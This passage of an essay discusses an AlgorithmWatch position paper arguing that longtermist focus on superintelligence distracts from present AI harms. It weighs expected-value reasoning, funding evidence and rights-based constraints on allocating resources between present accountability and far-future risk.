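In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that thinking about AI in this way draws attention away from the harm AI does now. When people treat superintelligence as inevitable, they ask how to make it safe and stop asking which kinds of AI a democracy should want. Companies may welcome this, because research on a distant disaster costs them little, while rules about discrimination, water use or election misinformation could affect their profits immediately.

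The paper also criticises the arithmetic. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of affecting the far future by an almost infinite number of later people gives a result that outweighs anything that affects only people alive today. The probabilities come from expert judgement about unprecedented events, so the calculation looks more precise than it is.

These are fair warnings, but in some of this field's calculations the far future has only limited weight. In Tarsney's model, public health is the better choice if nullifying events are common enough. If the risk of extinction stays constant, eliminating this century's risk is worth only as much as one century. Leaving out the numbers wouldn't remove the need for judgement, since a funder who supports only present concerns also assumes something about how much the future matters and whether anyone can affect it.

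The evidence that the long-run view takes resources from accountability work is incomplete. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that one of its fellowships placed an adviser with an American senator who helped lead the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about the far future have money and influence, but not that accountability work would otherwise have received that money. Some competition for legislators' time does seem likely, since that time is limited.

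Much of the work would also serve both purposes. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave governments unable to cooperate against threats to humanity's survival. Forethought's argument for working on the early effects of AI supports similar priorities. A regulator with the power to inspect a company's systems could look for discrimination this year and for dangerous capabilities later.

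Correcting a biased hiring program, by contrast, may matter a great deal to the people it rejects but have no noticeable effect on the year 3000, so the weight formula would give it very little weight. Müller and Spielkamp object that gains elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of somebody's basic rights. One reply is to rule out any plan that violates rights and use the formula only to choose among the rest. This would stop a funder from doing wrong in the name of the far future, but it wouldn't settle how much they should spend on preventing wrongs by other people. They could reserve a fixed part of their budget for that, so that funding to address present injustices wouldn't depend on a comparison with trillions of possible lives.
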